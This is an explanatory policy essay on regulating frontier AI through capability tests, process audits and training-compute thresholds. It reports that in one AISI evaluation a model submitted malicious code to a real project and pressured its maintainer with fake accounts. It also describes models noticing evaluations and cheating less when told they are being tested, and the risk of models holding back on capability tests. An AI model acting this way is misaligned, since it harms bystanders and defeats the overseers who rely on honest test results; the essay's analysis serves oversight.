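# Regulating AI without regulator-designed capability tests

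## What is a regulator-designed capability test, and why does it go out of date?

Governments that want to limit severe harm from artificial intelligence need to know what the strongest models can do, but they can learn little of this from a model's design. A model develops its abilities by training on enormous amounts of data, and its developers often discover them only by trying it out. A capability test, or capability evaluation, is a procedure for measuring what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. The most important tests for regulation are those of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A regulator-designed test is one for which a public authority sets the tasks, the scoring and the pass mark.

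Regulator-designed capability tests go out of date quickly, because a task that no model could do in spring may be routine for several by winter. One solution is a permanent public office whose staff keep writing new tests. The opposing view is that regulators should leave test design alone and rely on the amount of computation that went into a model, outside checks on how its developer manages risk, or a written argument in which the developer has to show that the model is safe enough. The choice depends partly on how a good public test works and how it stops working.

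### One cyber test from start to finish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its tests are close to what a regulator would have to write, though it is not a regulator itself. Many are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 95 such tasks in four tiers of difficulty. Each task covers a narrow skill, but a real intruder has to chain dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to attack.

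One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* divides the attack into 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. Evaluators give the model initial access to the network and an objective. The model then works on its own, issuing commands, reading the output and deciding what to try next, until it has taken over the network or reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes. The model gets feedback only on whether it has finished, not on partial progress, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI paper by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026). Software counts the completed steps. Evaluators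 repeat the test several times because the same model can succeed on one attempt and get stuck on the next.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Those figures depend on elicitation, meaning the effort, tools and computing budget that evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance. Some of it is mundane. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, when a model's working record grew too long, software replaced the earlier part with a summary the model had written, so that the model could continue.

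AISI published the scores without a pass mark. A regulator would need one, and its choice would determine which models fail. If completing the range even once in ten attempts counted as failing, Mythos Preview would fail. So would OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished twice in ten, and the Chinese model Kimi K3, which finished once in ten when the American and British institutes tested it together, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes. If a model failed only when it completed the range in most attempts, all three would pass.

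Ten attempts is also a small sample. If a model succeeds one time in ten on average, and the attempts are independent, there is about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that it will fail all ten and be cleared even under the strict rule. An attacker who could run the same model ten times would have about a 65% chance of getting in at least once.

A person then has to judge what the score means outside the simulation, because scoring software can't. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

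### How a fixed test loses its value

Tests go out of date most visibly when models reach the top score. No model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025; a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. AISI warned at the time that ranges without defences would soon stop separating the strongest models, and it began building harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has much better security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

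So a range built with a specialist security company, SpecterOps, and with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, went from impossible to fully solved between one generation of models and the next. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives reasons not to read too much into the result: the models' safeguards were off, no human or AI team responded to the intrusion, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These conditions make the score a weaker guide to performance on real networks, but the test still can't rank the two models that beat it or show how much further a later one has gone. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) had described the same problem across the field in July, weeks before an American deadline for new testing standards.

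Better elicitation can make a test result out of date even if the model hasn't changed. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the cyber range The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If the test had been capped at 10 million, no model would have completed it, and Mythos Preview would have appeared unable to take over a company network.

The effect is systematic. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because the computation a model needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. The longest tasks also tend to be the ones a regulator worries about. AISI expresses cyber ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from roughly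 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, so a low cap understates the speed of progress as well as its level. More tokens help a great deal where a model can check its own work, as it can in hacking, but they don't help everywhere. On a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. Attackers can afford large budgets too. By Zorz's account, the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168.

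A model's test results also depend on its harness, the software that surrounds it and connects it to its tools. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap. A regulator who had cleared the other 17 models based on the original ranking would have had to reassess them.

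Tasks can also leak into training data. If a puzzle and its solution are on the internet, a later model may have been trained on both, so its score may reflect memory as well as skill. The public evidence for this in hacking tests is thin. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the model scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench and 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Memorised answers may account for much of the drop, but the new tasks may simply be harder, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell.

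Test writers can reduce the problem by using real software with no planted flaws and no route laid out in advance. The security evaluator Irregular does this, although some of its challenges may depend on a known vulnerability that a model could have read about. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones, and none in the top tier. The higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that human difficulty labels are an unreliable basis for a pass mark.

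A test can also miss a danger because nobody thought to look for it. In July 2026 AISI was running a cyber capability evaluation in which it had given models internet access, since a real attacker would have it. Some models acted against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI (2026) found that, in the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. The evaluation was designed to measure how well models hack, so a regulator reading only the hacking score would not have learned that some models had failed to stay within the limits of the task.

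Finally, models notice that they are in a test. This is called evaluation awareness, and it can change how a model behaves. When AISI examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the finding, explains that these cases are test runs.

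Evidence that models act on the possibility that they are being tested is patchier than evidence that they consider it. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little idea of the direction or size of the effect on those choices. A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives some indication. In an environment designed to tempt the model to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line barely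 changed the rate (from 57% to 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Both the 96% figure and the cheating experiment concern conduct. In a capability test, a model's awareness that it is being tested does damage mainly if the model responds by doing less than it can. The Zero Energy results give no sign of that, since two models won every completed run, but a poor result would not have ruled it out. Unless the answers have leaked, a high score on a cyber range is hard to fake, because the model either took over the network or didn't. When a regulator lets a model through, it relies on a low score, which might mean that the model lacks the skill, that the budget was too small, that the harness was poor, or that the model held back.

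### The case for a permanent test-writing office

This can be read as an argument for more public testing. If tests expire, somebody has to replace them, and a body that hires evaluators for one round and then disbands will always be using outdated tests. AISI is the best example of the alternative. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems since its founding in 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its cyber work has moved from questions in a chat window to capture-the-flag tasks to simulated networks, each harder than the last. Less than eight months separated the first completion of The Last Ones from the publication of results on Zero Energy. A legislature could not have written the Zero Energy range into a statute, and an office with no staff between crises could hardly have built it.

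A public office can also keep its tasks secret, which slows leakage, and draw on the knowledge of security agencies. It can run every developer's model under the same conditions, which is important because budgets and tools greatly affect the scores. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets for this reason. The office has no product to sell, and it has experienced people to investigate when a test turns up something unexpected, as in July.

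The weaknesses of the case are practical but not minor. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, while the cost of computation rose. Testing dangerous abilities is also dangerous. After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation activity could resume. If the law had required a government test before every release, a pause like that would have forced a choice between delaying new models and releasing them untested. More staff and money would ease these problems, but it is much less certain that they would let a public office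 keep up with models that improve this fast.

### Four tasks that every approach must assign

The word "testing" covers several jobs, and someone who delegates one can easily forget that the others remain. The Last Ones involved four: (1) choosing which models the institute would examine (Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview), (2) producing the evidence by building the range and running the attempts, (3) judging what three completions in ten implied for a real company's network, and (4) acting on that judgement. In response to the results, AISI only advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep proper logs. A regulator might instead delay a release or require stronger safeguards.

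Different bodies can decide who is covered, produce evidence, judge it and act on the judgement. The alternatives to a public test office divide these tasks differently. A compute threshold imposes legal duties on a developer once the compute used to train its model passes a set amount. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in FLOP. In a process audit, an outsider checks whether a developer has sound procedures for managing risk and follows them. In a safety case, the developer argues step by step that its system is safe enough for a particular use, and backs up each step with evidence.

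None of these requires a regulator to design a capability test, but they may still rely on one. When AISI set out its plans for safety cases in 2024, it observed that existing models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so an argument from capability evaluations was enough for those risks. A developer who makes that argument today offers a low score as proof that its model lacks those abilities, and somebody has to decide whether to believe it.

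## Why might a regulator leave the choice of tests to developers?

A regulator might let a developer choose the tests because the developer knows more about its model. The developer has the training data, the unreleased versions of the model and the engineers who ran the failed experiments. The regulator has only what the developer hands over and what it can learn during a limited period of access. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, a 2025 article on AI regulation, give this gap as one reason regulators can't write detailed rules for AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, agree that frontier developers have the fullest information about what their models can do and what risks they pose.

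However, developers can know more than the regulator and still know too little to choose the tests well. Much of their advantage is access, which a law could give to outsiders.

Coglianese and Crum put more weight on the variety of AI systems. A rule is a generalisation, and it works when the things it covers are alike, stay alike and cause harm in ways people understand. AI systems recommend films, screen for cancer and drive cars, and one catalogue lists more than 1,000 risks from them. A uniform test can still make sense for AI with a narrow job. For example, a car's AI-assisted brakes can take the same test as any other brakes. A uniform test is much harder to write for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list its uses in advance.

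This argument is weaker for frontier models than for AI as a whole, because only a few companies make them and regulators worry most about a fairly short list of severe harms. AISI could run The Last Ones on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and a Chinese company without building a new network for each. But models need different tools and amounts of computation to perform at their best, so a uniform test can mislead. For example, Booz Allen's ranking showed a gap between models that a cheap harness later closed.

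Once a test has legal consequences, developers also have a reason to train for it. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities gets the model released, so a developer could train the model to do badly on tasks like those in the test while leaving related skills intact. This can happen without cheating, because engineers who know which tasks could block a release will naturally deal with those first. Keeping the tasks secret helps, but a developer learns something about them whenever a model fails the test.

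Letting developers choose their own tests can keep the whole industry from preparing for the same one. If five companies use five different tests, a blind spot in one test may not exist in all of them. But a developer can prepare for its own tests even more easily than for a regulator's, since it knows the tasks before training starts.

AI may also change faster than lawmakers can update the tests they require. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the US government didn't require belts in new cars until 1968, as Bommasani and colleagues recount. AISI's hardest cyber range went from unbeaten to fully solved within one generation of models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma this creates for governments, which may lock in a policy that doesn't work if they act early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. If the law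 requires only that developers test properly, the tests can change while the law stays the same. A legislature could get some of this flexibility by letting an agency revise its own tests. AISI already replaces its ranges as models beat them, though that is easier for an institute whose scores don't decide whether a company may sell its model.

Finally, an official pass may make people careless. Coglianese and Crum dislike the word "guardrail" because a roadside barrier works without anyone attending to it, and they worry that companies would treat fixed rules for AI the same way. They describe a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, in which a self-driving car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to classify her correctly. The human who was supposed to take over was allegedly watching television on her phone. The crash shows how easily someone can stop watching a machine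 that is supposed to be safe, although no official test certificate caused that lapse. A pass could make a developer or its customers similarly inattentive, even if the model had passed by luck. An approved safety plan could do the same, so this is mainly a reason to keep checking whichever instrument a regulator uses.

### Rules about management

Regulators of food plants and chemical works faced similar problems long before AI. In 2003 Cary Coglianese, a law professor who also co-wrote *Leashes, not guardrails*, and David Lazer published a theory of the regulators' solution, which they called management-based regulation. They contrasted it with rules about means and rules about outcomes.

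A rule about means might require a juice factory to heat its juice to a certain temperature. A rule about outcomes might set a maximum number of bacteria per litre and leave the method to the factory. A management-based rule requires the factory to work out where germs could get into its own juice, choose controls, monitor them and change the plan when something goes wrong. American regulators adopted this approach for juice, seafood and meat, as Coglianese and Nash describe in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*.

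A regulator can reasonably prescribe a method when it knows what works and the same method suits nearly every firm. If firms need different methods, it can require an outcome instead, as long as somebody can measure the result reliably, preferably before anyone is harmed. Management-based regulation is for cases where firms differ too much for a single method and the outcome is too hard to measure. It leaves decisions to those who, as Coglianese and Lazer put it, "possess the most information about risks and potential control methods".

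For a frontier model, a rule about means might forbid certain training data. A regulator-designed test with a pass mark is a rule about outcomes. For example, the model may not complete The Last Ones on more than a set number of attempts. Under a management-based rule, the developer would have to work out how its model could help an intruder, choose tests that would reveal this, decide in advance which results would stop a release, and keep records that an outsider could check.

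People sometimes call management-based rules "performance-based" because both kinds leave a firm free to choose its methods. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, the closing chapter of a 2018 American report on safety regulation in hazardous industries, calls this label misleading. A management-based rule requires a firm to take certain steps, not to achieve a certain result. A developer could therefore comply fully with such a rule and still release a dangerous model.

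According to The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), the success of this approach depends partly on whether the regulator can support and motivate compliance and whether firms can plan for their own risks. Frontier developers should be able to do this planning, since they have money and technical staff. It is more doubtful that the regulator can support and motivate their compliance.

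### What the regulator would still have to do

Coglianese and Crum propose a leash as an alternative to the guardrail. A leash lets a dog explore, but it protects passers-by only if someone holds it. In their version of management-based AI regulation, a developer would document what its system is for, identify how it could fail or cause harm, act on what it found, check whether that worked, and repeat the process. The law could require adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, but leave the choice of attacks to the developer. It could also include a few specific commands where the right response is obvious. For example, a chatbot might have to give crisis hotline details when a user asks how to harm themselves.

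The regulator would still have to decide which systems the rules cover, and whether coverage depends on the compute used in training or on something about the company. It would also have to decide which management steps are compulsory, how much detail to require, and whether test results go only to officials or also to the public. For a system with a bad record, Coglianese and Crum suggest more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results, or even official approval of the developer's plan followed by periodic reviews.

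They also expect some companies to produce plans purely for show unless somebody keeps checking. They propose audits but leave open whether regulators or third parties should carry them out. This gap matters because a regulator who approves a developer's plan is also approving its choice of tests, and so has to know whether those tests are any good.

### Do such rules change what companies do?

The best evidence comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, 14 US states passed laws requiring factories to review their production and plan how to reduce the risk from these chemicals. The laws set no limit on pollution, and some required little more than an "appropriate" plan. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time and compared those subject to the laws with those that weren't. Comparing changes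 in pollution is fairer than comparing levels, because some plants started out dirtier and a national trend would affect both groups.

Plants subject to the laws cut the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than other plants did, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash report that, in an earlier version of the work, these plants cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes) more than comparable plants. Without a baseline, we can't tell what share of a plant's pollution that was, but the figure suggests that compulsory planning reduced pollution.

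The 14 states may have differed from the others in ways that also reduced pollution, and comparing changes only partly solves that problem. The plants also reported their own data, and *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a separate study of pollution-prevention plans, notes that better monitoring could raise or lower reported releases depending on how well regulators can verify them. Some firms may also have cut their use of a chemical just enough to avoid the planning requirement, which would have done little for safety.

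Requiring firms to plan can work because looking for problems costs money. A factory manager may not search for a cheaper, cleaner process if the likely saving is small, even if one exists. If the law makes the manager search and the manager finds one, the factory has a reason to use it. The same could happen when a developer has to look for dangerous abilities and finds one that is easy to fix. But participants at the research conference that Coglianese and Nash summarise doubted that planning alone would lead firms to make large investments or change their business strategy. Holding back a finished model for several months is probably that kind of decision for an AI developer.

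Results from other programmes were mixed. More than 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal scheme and reduced their environmental impact, but many of the improvements had happened before it began. In a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities, those that had adopted environmental management systems at their customers' insistence reported improvements in recycling, energy use and spill prevention, but no significant improvements in air or water emissions. Neither case involved a legal duty to plan, so Bennear's study is the most relevant of these to a regulator.

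Coglianese and Nash concluded that management-based strategies were worth using but too unreliable to be the mainstay of environmental protection. Two decades later, Coglianese recommended management-based regulation as the main approach to AI. These positions are compatible, because a factory's emissions are much easier to measure than most harms from AI. But the planning laws of the 1990s supplemented ordinary pollution rules, and several conference participants believed that management-based strategies work only, or work best, when tougher regulation is a credible threat. For instance, researchers credited much of the improvement from a clean-up of the Charles River in Boston to enforcement actions taken after the government set its goals. A management-based law for AI would have far less conventional regulation behind it.

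This evidence is even harder to apply to catastrophic risks. Bennear could count pounds of chemicals, and Coglianese and Crum also cite a fall in foodborne illness after the adoption of food safety planning rules, but nobody can make such a comparison for a disaster that has never happened. The National Academies found a lack of systematic research on which regulatory designs work under which conditions, and suggested that regulators and industry track near misses as a partial substitute. Near misses have already occurred in AI, such as when a model submitted malicious code to a real software project during AISI's July evaluation.

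### Trusting developers and checking on them

The company that knows the most about a danger is also in the best position to hide it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for expert advice on frontier AI in September 2024, and the resulting report by Bommasani and colleagues describes industries where companies hid dangers they knew about. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet in 1954 they were paying for public statements that emphasised uncertainty. American cigarette packs carried no compulsory warning until 1966. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative.

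Bommasani and colleagues argue that a government should use AI companies' expertise without relying on their word, an approach they call "trust but verify". Developers would publish more about their safety practices and the tests they run before release. Outside evaluators would have legal protection for checking those claims, and employees could report problems without losing their jobs. Disclosure was limited in 2024, when an index of 14 major developers gave them an average of 31% for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release.

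California's frontier AI law, SB 53, follows this approach by letting companies design their own risk management and giving government bodies the power to verify what they claim. Singer and colleagues present the law partly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Leaving the choice of tests to developers could also help with this, because if companies try different tests and disclose how they went, a regulator can learn which ones are worth requiring. That works only if the disclosures are detailed enough to reveal a bad test.

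### Telling a good plan from good paperwork

In a passage that Coglianese and Nash quote, Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge the main weakness of their own theory. They warn that the conditions that make it hard for a government to set technical or performance standards may also make it hard to tell what good management is. Regulators turn to management-based rules when they don't know the right method and can't measure the result, so an inspector has little to go on except the plan itself.

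Suppose a developer reports that its model never got through The Last Ones, a simulated company network, but allowed it only 10 million tokens per attempt. The developer's file is complete, its staff are trained, and it set the pass mark in advance. A regulator who knows that the token budget is too small would send the test back, but one who doesn't would accept the low score and let the model through. Coglianese and Nash describe the unfairness that could follow if some firms earn credit for empty formalities while others do the real work but go unrewarded because they lack the formalities. Auditors might also disagree about the same plan.

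The best reply is that judging a test takes less expertise than designing one. AISI needed outside specialists to build Zero Energy, but someone reviewing a developer's cyber test could start by asking how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, and whether its performance was still improving when it reached its token limit. If it was, the reviewer could tell the developer to rerun the test with a higher limit. These questions should also stay useful for longer than the tasks, because they apply to any cyber range, regardless of its age or difficulty.

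In an example from outside cybersecurity, Coglianese and Crum suggest that someone reviewing the self-driving car company's plan before the Arizona crash might have recommended more testing at night. A reviewer could notice that gap without being able to build a self-driving car. Reviewers who see several developers' plans could also ask why one of them left out a test that the others ran. Their job would be easier if the developer had the burden of proof, because then an unanswered question would count against the release.

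But this reduces the regulator's work more than its need for expertise. To judge a low score, a reviewer has to know what a competent attempt would have looked like, and the people who know that best are often the ones who build tests. The absence of a necessary test is also harder to notice than a fault in an existing one. A reviewer who asked only whether AISI's July evaluation measured hacking well could have approved it without considering what the models might do to bystanders. A reviewer who had never built a cyber range might also not think to ask about a small detail like the misconfigured router in Zero Energy. A regulator that stops designing tests altogether may therefore find it harder, over time, to keep people who can judge them.

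## Can a training-compute threshold replace a capability test?

A regulator that doubts its ability to judge capability tests might prefer to rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anyone with the training records can calculate it without running a test, and the result doesn't depend on the token budget, the harness or whether the model detects that it is being tested.

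A compute threshold can do the first of the four tasks involved in The Last Ones, choosing which models to examine. To replace the test, it would also have to indicate how dangerous a model is, which it can do only if training compute correlates closely with ability.

### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts as the model tries to predict one token after another. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That gives six operations per parameter per token:

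training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For example, Meta reports that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active ones.

The other common method multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on a faster chip, the H100. At top speed that would come to 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, but the chips averaged only about 40% of that speed, so the total was about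 4.4 × 10²⁵. The two methods agree to within a fifth. Without the adjustment for actual speed, the estimate would be above 10²⁶, the threshold in California's SB 53.

Small errors in measuring compute rarely matter, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. Deciding which operations to count is harder. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and exclude post-training, which includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for doing tasks well. They argued that the research linking compute to ability was about pre-training, that fine-tuning usually added only around 1% to the total, and that counting it would force a regulator to recalculate the total every time another company adapted the model.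 But they also cited estimates that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A count that excludes it could therefore greatly underestimate what the model can do.

European and Californian lawmakers chose broader counts. A recital of the EU's AI Act includes the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, meaning training text written by other models. California's SB 53 includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest counting by default all computation that directly contributes to updating a released model's parameters, with specific exclusions allowed. They think the Act's phrase "cumulative amount of computation" still needs clarifying.

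Distillation makes a model's training compute hard to count, because a smaller "student" model is trained to imitate the detailed outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and the student 2 × 10²⁵. Neither reaches a threshold of 10²⁶ alone, but together they total 1.1 × 10²⁶. Much of the student's ability comes from the teacher, so leaving out the teacher's compute seems wrong. But if one teacher has ten students, adding its full compute to each student's total would count the same operations ten times.

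### Why lawmakers chose compute anyway

A capability test can't be run until there is a model to test. But developers have to book chips for a large training run well in advance, so they can tell before training starts whether they will cross a compute threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify the authorities when they commit the resources for pre-training, which would give a regulator months of warning.

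Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud company knows how much computing its customers used and can confirm the amount without revealing how the model works. An inspector can compare the hardware estimate with the one based on parameters and ask about any large gap. Undeclared training runs are harder to find, and Erben and colleagues discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters to address this. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small companies and universities without a separate exemption.

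EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. It can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the figure President Biden used in a 2023 executive order that has since been revoked. The state's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions so that they still describe frontier models, but only the legislature can make the change. Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU threshold but below California's.

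Neither threshold determines what a developer must do to make its model safe, and Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold shouldn't. They call compute "a crude proxy for model capabilities" and a cruder one for risk. They would use the threshold as a first filter, to identify which developers must notify the regulator and examine their models. The results, including those of capability tests, would then inform the choice of safeguards. Doctors use age in much the same way when they invite everyone over 60 for a scan and use the results to decide on treatment. Heim and Koessler also allow precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, if a developer can drop them when they prove unnecessary.

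Erben and colleagues would rely even less on the compute threshold. They recommend using it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because improvements in training methods make it increasingly difficult to match a compute figure to any fixed level of ability. They acknowledge that much of their guidance rests on limited data and informal conversations with company staff, since the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only developer of new reasoning models that had shared details of its training. The two studies also share an author, Lennart Heim, so their agreement that compute is the best available filter is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be.

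### What a count of operations misses

A training-compute total counts every operation as equally useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, challenged this assumption in a 2025 article written with policy researchers at Google DeepMind. The article compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that had extra training in step-by-step reasoning and could think for longer before answering. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions and 50% on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI estimated that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. OpenAI hasn't said exactly how the two models are related, so the estimate is partly guesswork.

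Compute for reasoning training was also growing quickly, by about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. If both trends had continued, reasoning training would have gone from using a tenth as much compute as pre-training to using the same amount in four to seven months. Growth that fast can't last long, but a few months would have been enough to undermine the argument that post-training is too small to count.

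Developers also use compute in ways that standard counts leave out. Besides distillation, Epoch AI points to reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Training and running them can take a lot of compute, and the quality of their grades affects what the other model learns. The EU does count compute used to generate synthetic data, but it is getting harder to decide what to include. For Kimi K2, an earlier model in the same Chinese series as Kimi K3, the developers used models to generate practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. It isn't obvious how much of that compute should count toward Kimi K2's total.

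The remaining problem is that a better harness can make a model more capable after training, as it did in Booz Allen's hacking tests, without adding to its training compute.

Epoch AI expects the strongest abilities to keep appearing among the models that use the most compute. That is enough for a threshold to work as a first filter, so Epoch AI doesn't conclude that governments should give up on thresholds. But it warns that training compute could eventually fail even as a first filter, and suggests adding capability evaluations or regulating organisations or particular uses of AI. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because training compute leaves out much of what makes models better.

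### How fast a fixed line decays

Even a perfect count of training compute would become a less reliable guide to a model's abilities over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

Suppose a model needs 10²⁷ operations today to reach some dangerous level of hacking skill, and the legal line is 10²⁶. The regulator has a tenfold margin. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the margin runs out after

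years = log(10) / log(*g*)

A model that needs ten times the threshold compute today will need less as training methods improve. If the compute needed for the same capability falls sixfold a year, a developer can build an equally dangerous model without crossing the threshold after about 1.3 years. If it falls threefold a year, this takes about 2.1 years. Halving the rate of improvement gives the regulator less than ten extra months.

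A regulator could keep lowering the threshold. To track a fixed level of ability for three years at the sixfold annual rate, it would have to divide 10²⁶ by 216, which gives about 4.6 × 10²³, close to the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The law would then cover a great many developers, and many of them would have models far below the dangerous level because they wouldn't be using the best methods.

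Heim and Koessler give reasons to raise the threshold instead. Experience may show that models just above it pose little risk. Cheaper computing may bring smaller companies over it that struggle with the paperwork. Society may also get better at withstanding attacks, so a capability that was alarming one year might be tolerable a few years later.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A regulator worried about a specific ability, such as taking over a company network, will usually have to lower the threshold as training gets more efficient. A regulator who wants to cover the 10 to 20 strongest models may have to raise it if the largest training runs keep growing. Both the EU's "high-impact capabilities" and California's instruction to describe the frontier point towards the second aim. But a model that could attack a hospital with weak defences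 is no less dangerous to it once twenty stronger models exist.

### Anthropic's disclosure and the dispute over 10²⁵

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

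The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification on X that the low figures include post-training, so they don't come from leaving out reinforcement learning. In the replies, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" means the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. If they did, California's threshold would still cover the models that matter most and would work better than the headline suggests. But a model just below the strongest can still be dangerous. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, also reports Kaplan's prediction that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

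The disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can check compute. They can with the records, but outside experts who lacked them had been overestimating Anthropic's compute, in some cases by enough to place a model above a legal threshold it had not reached.

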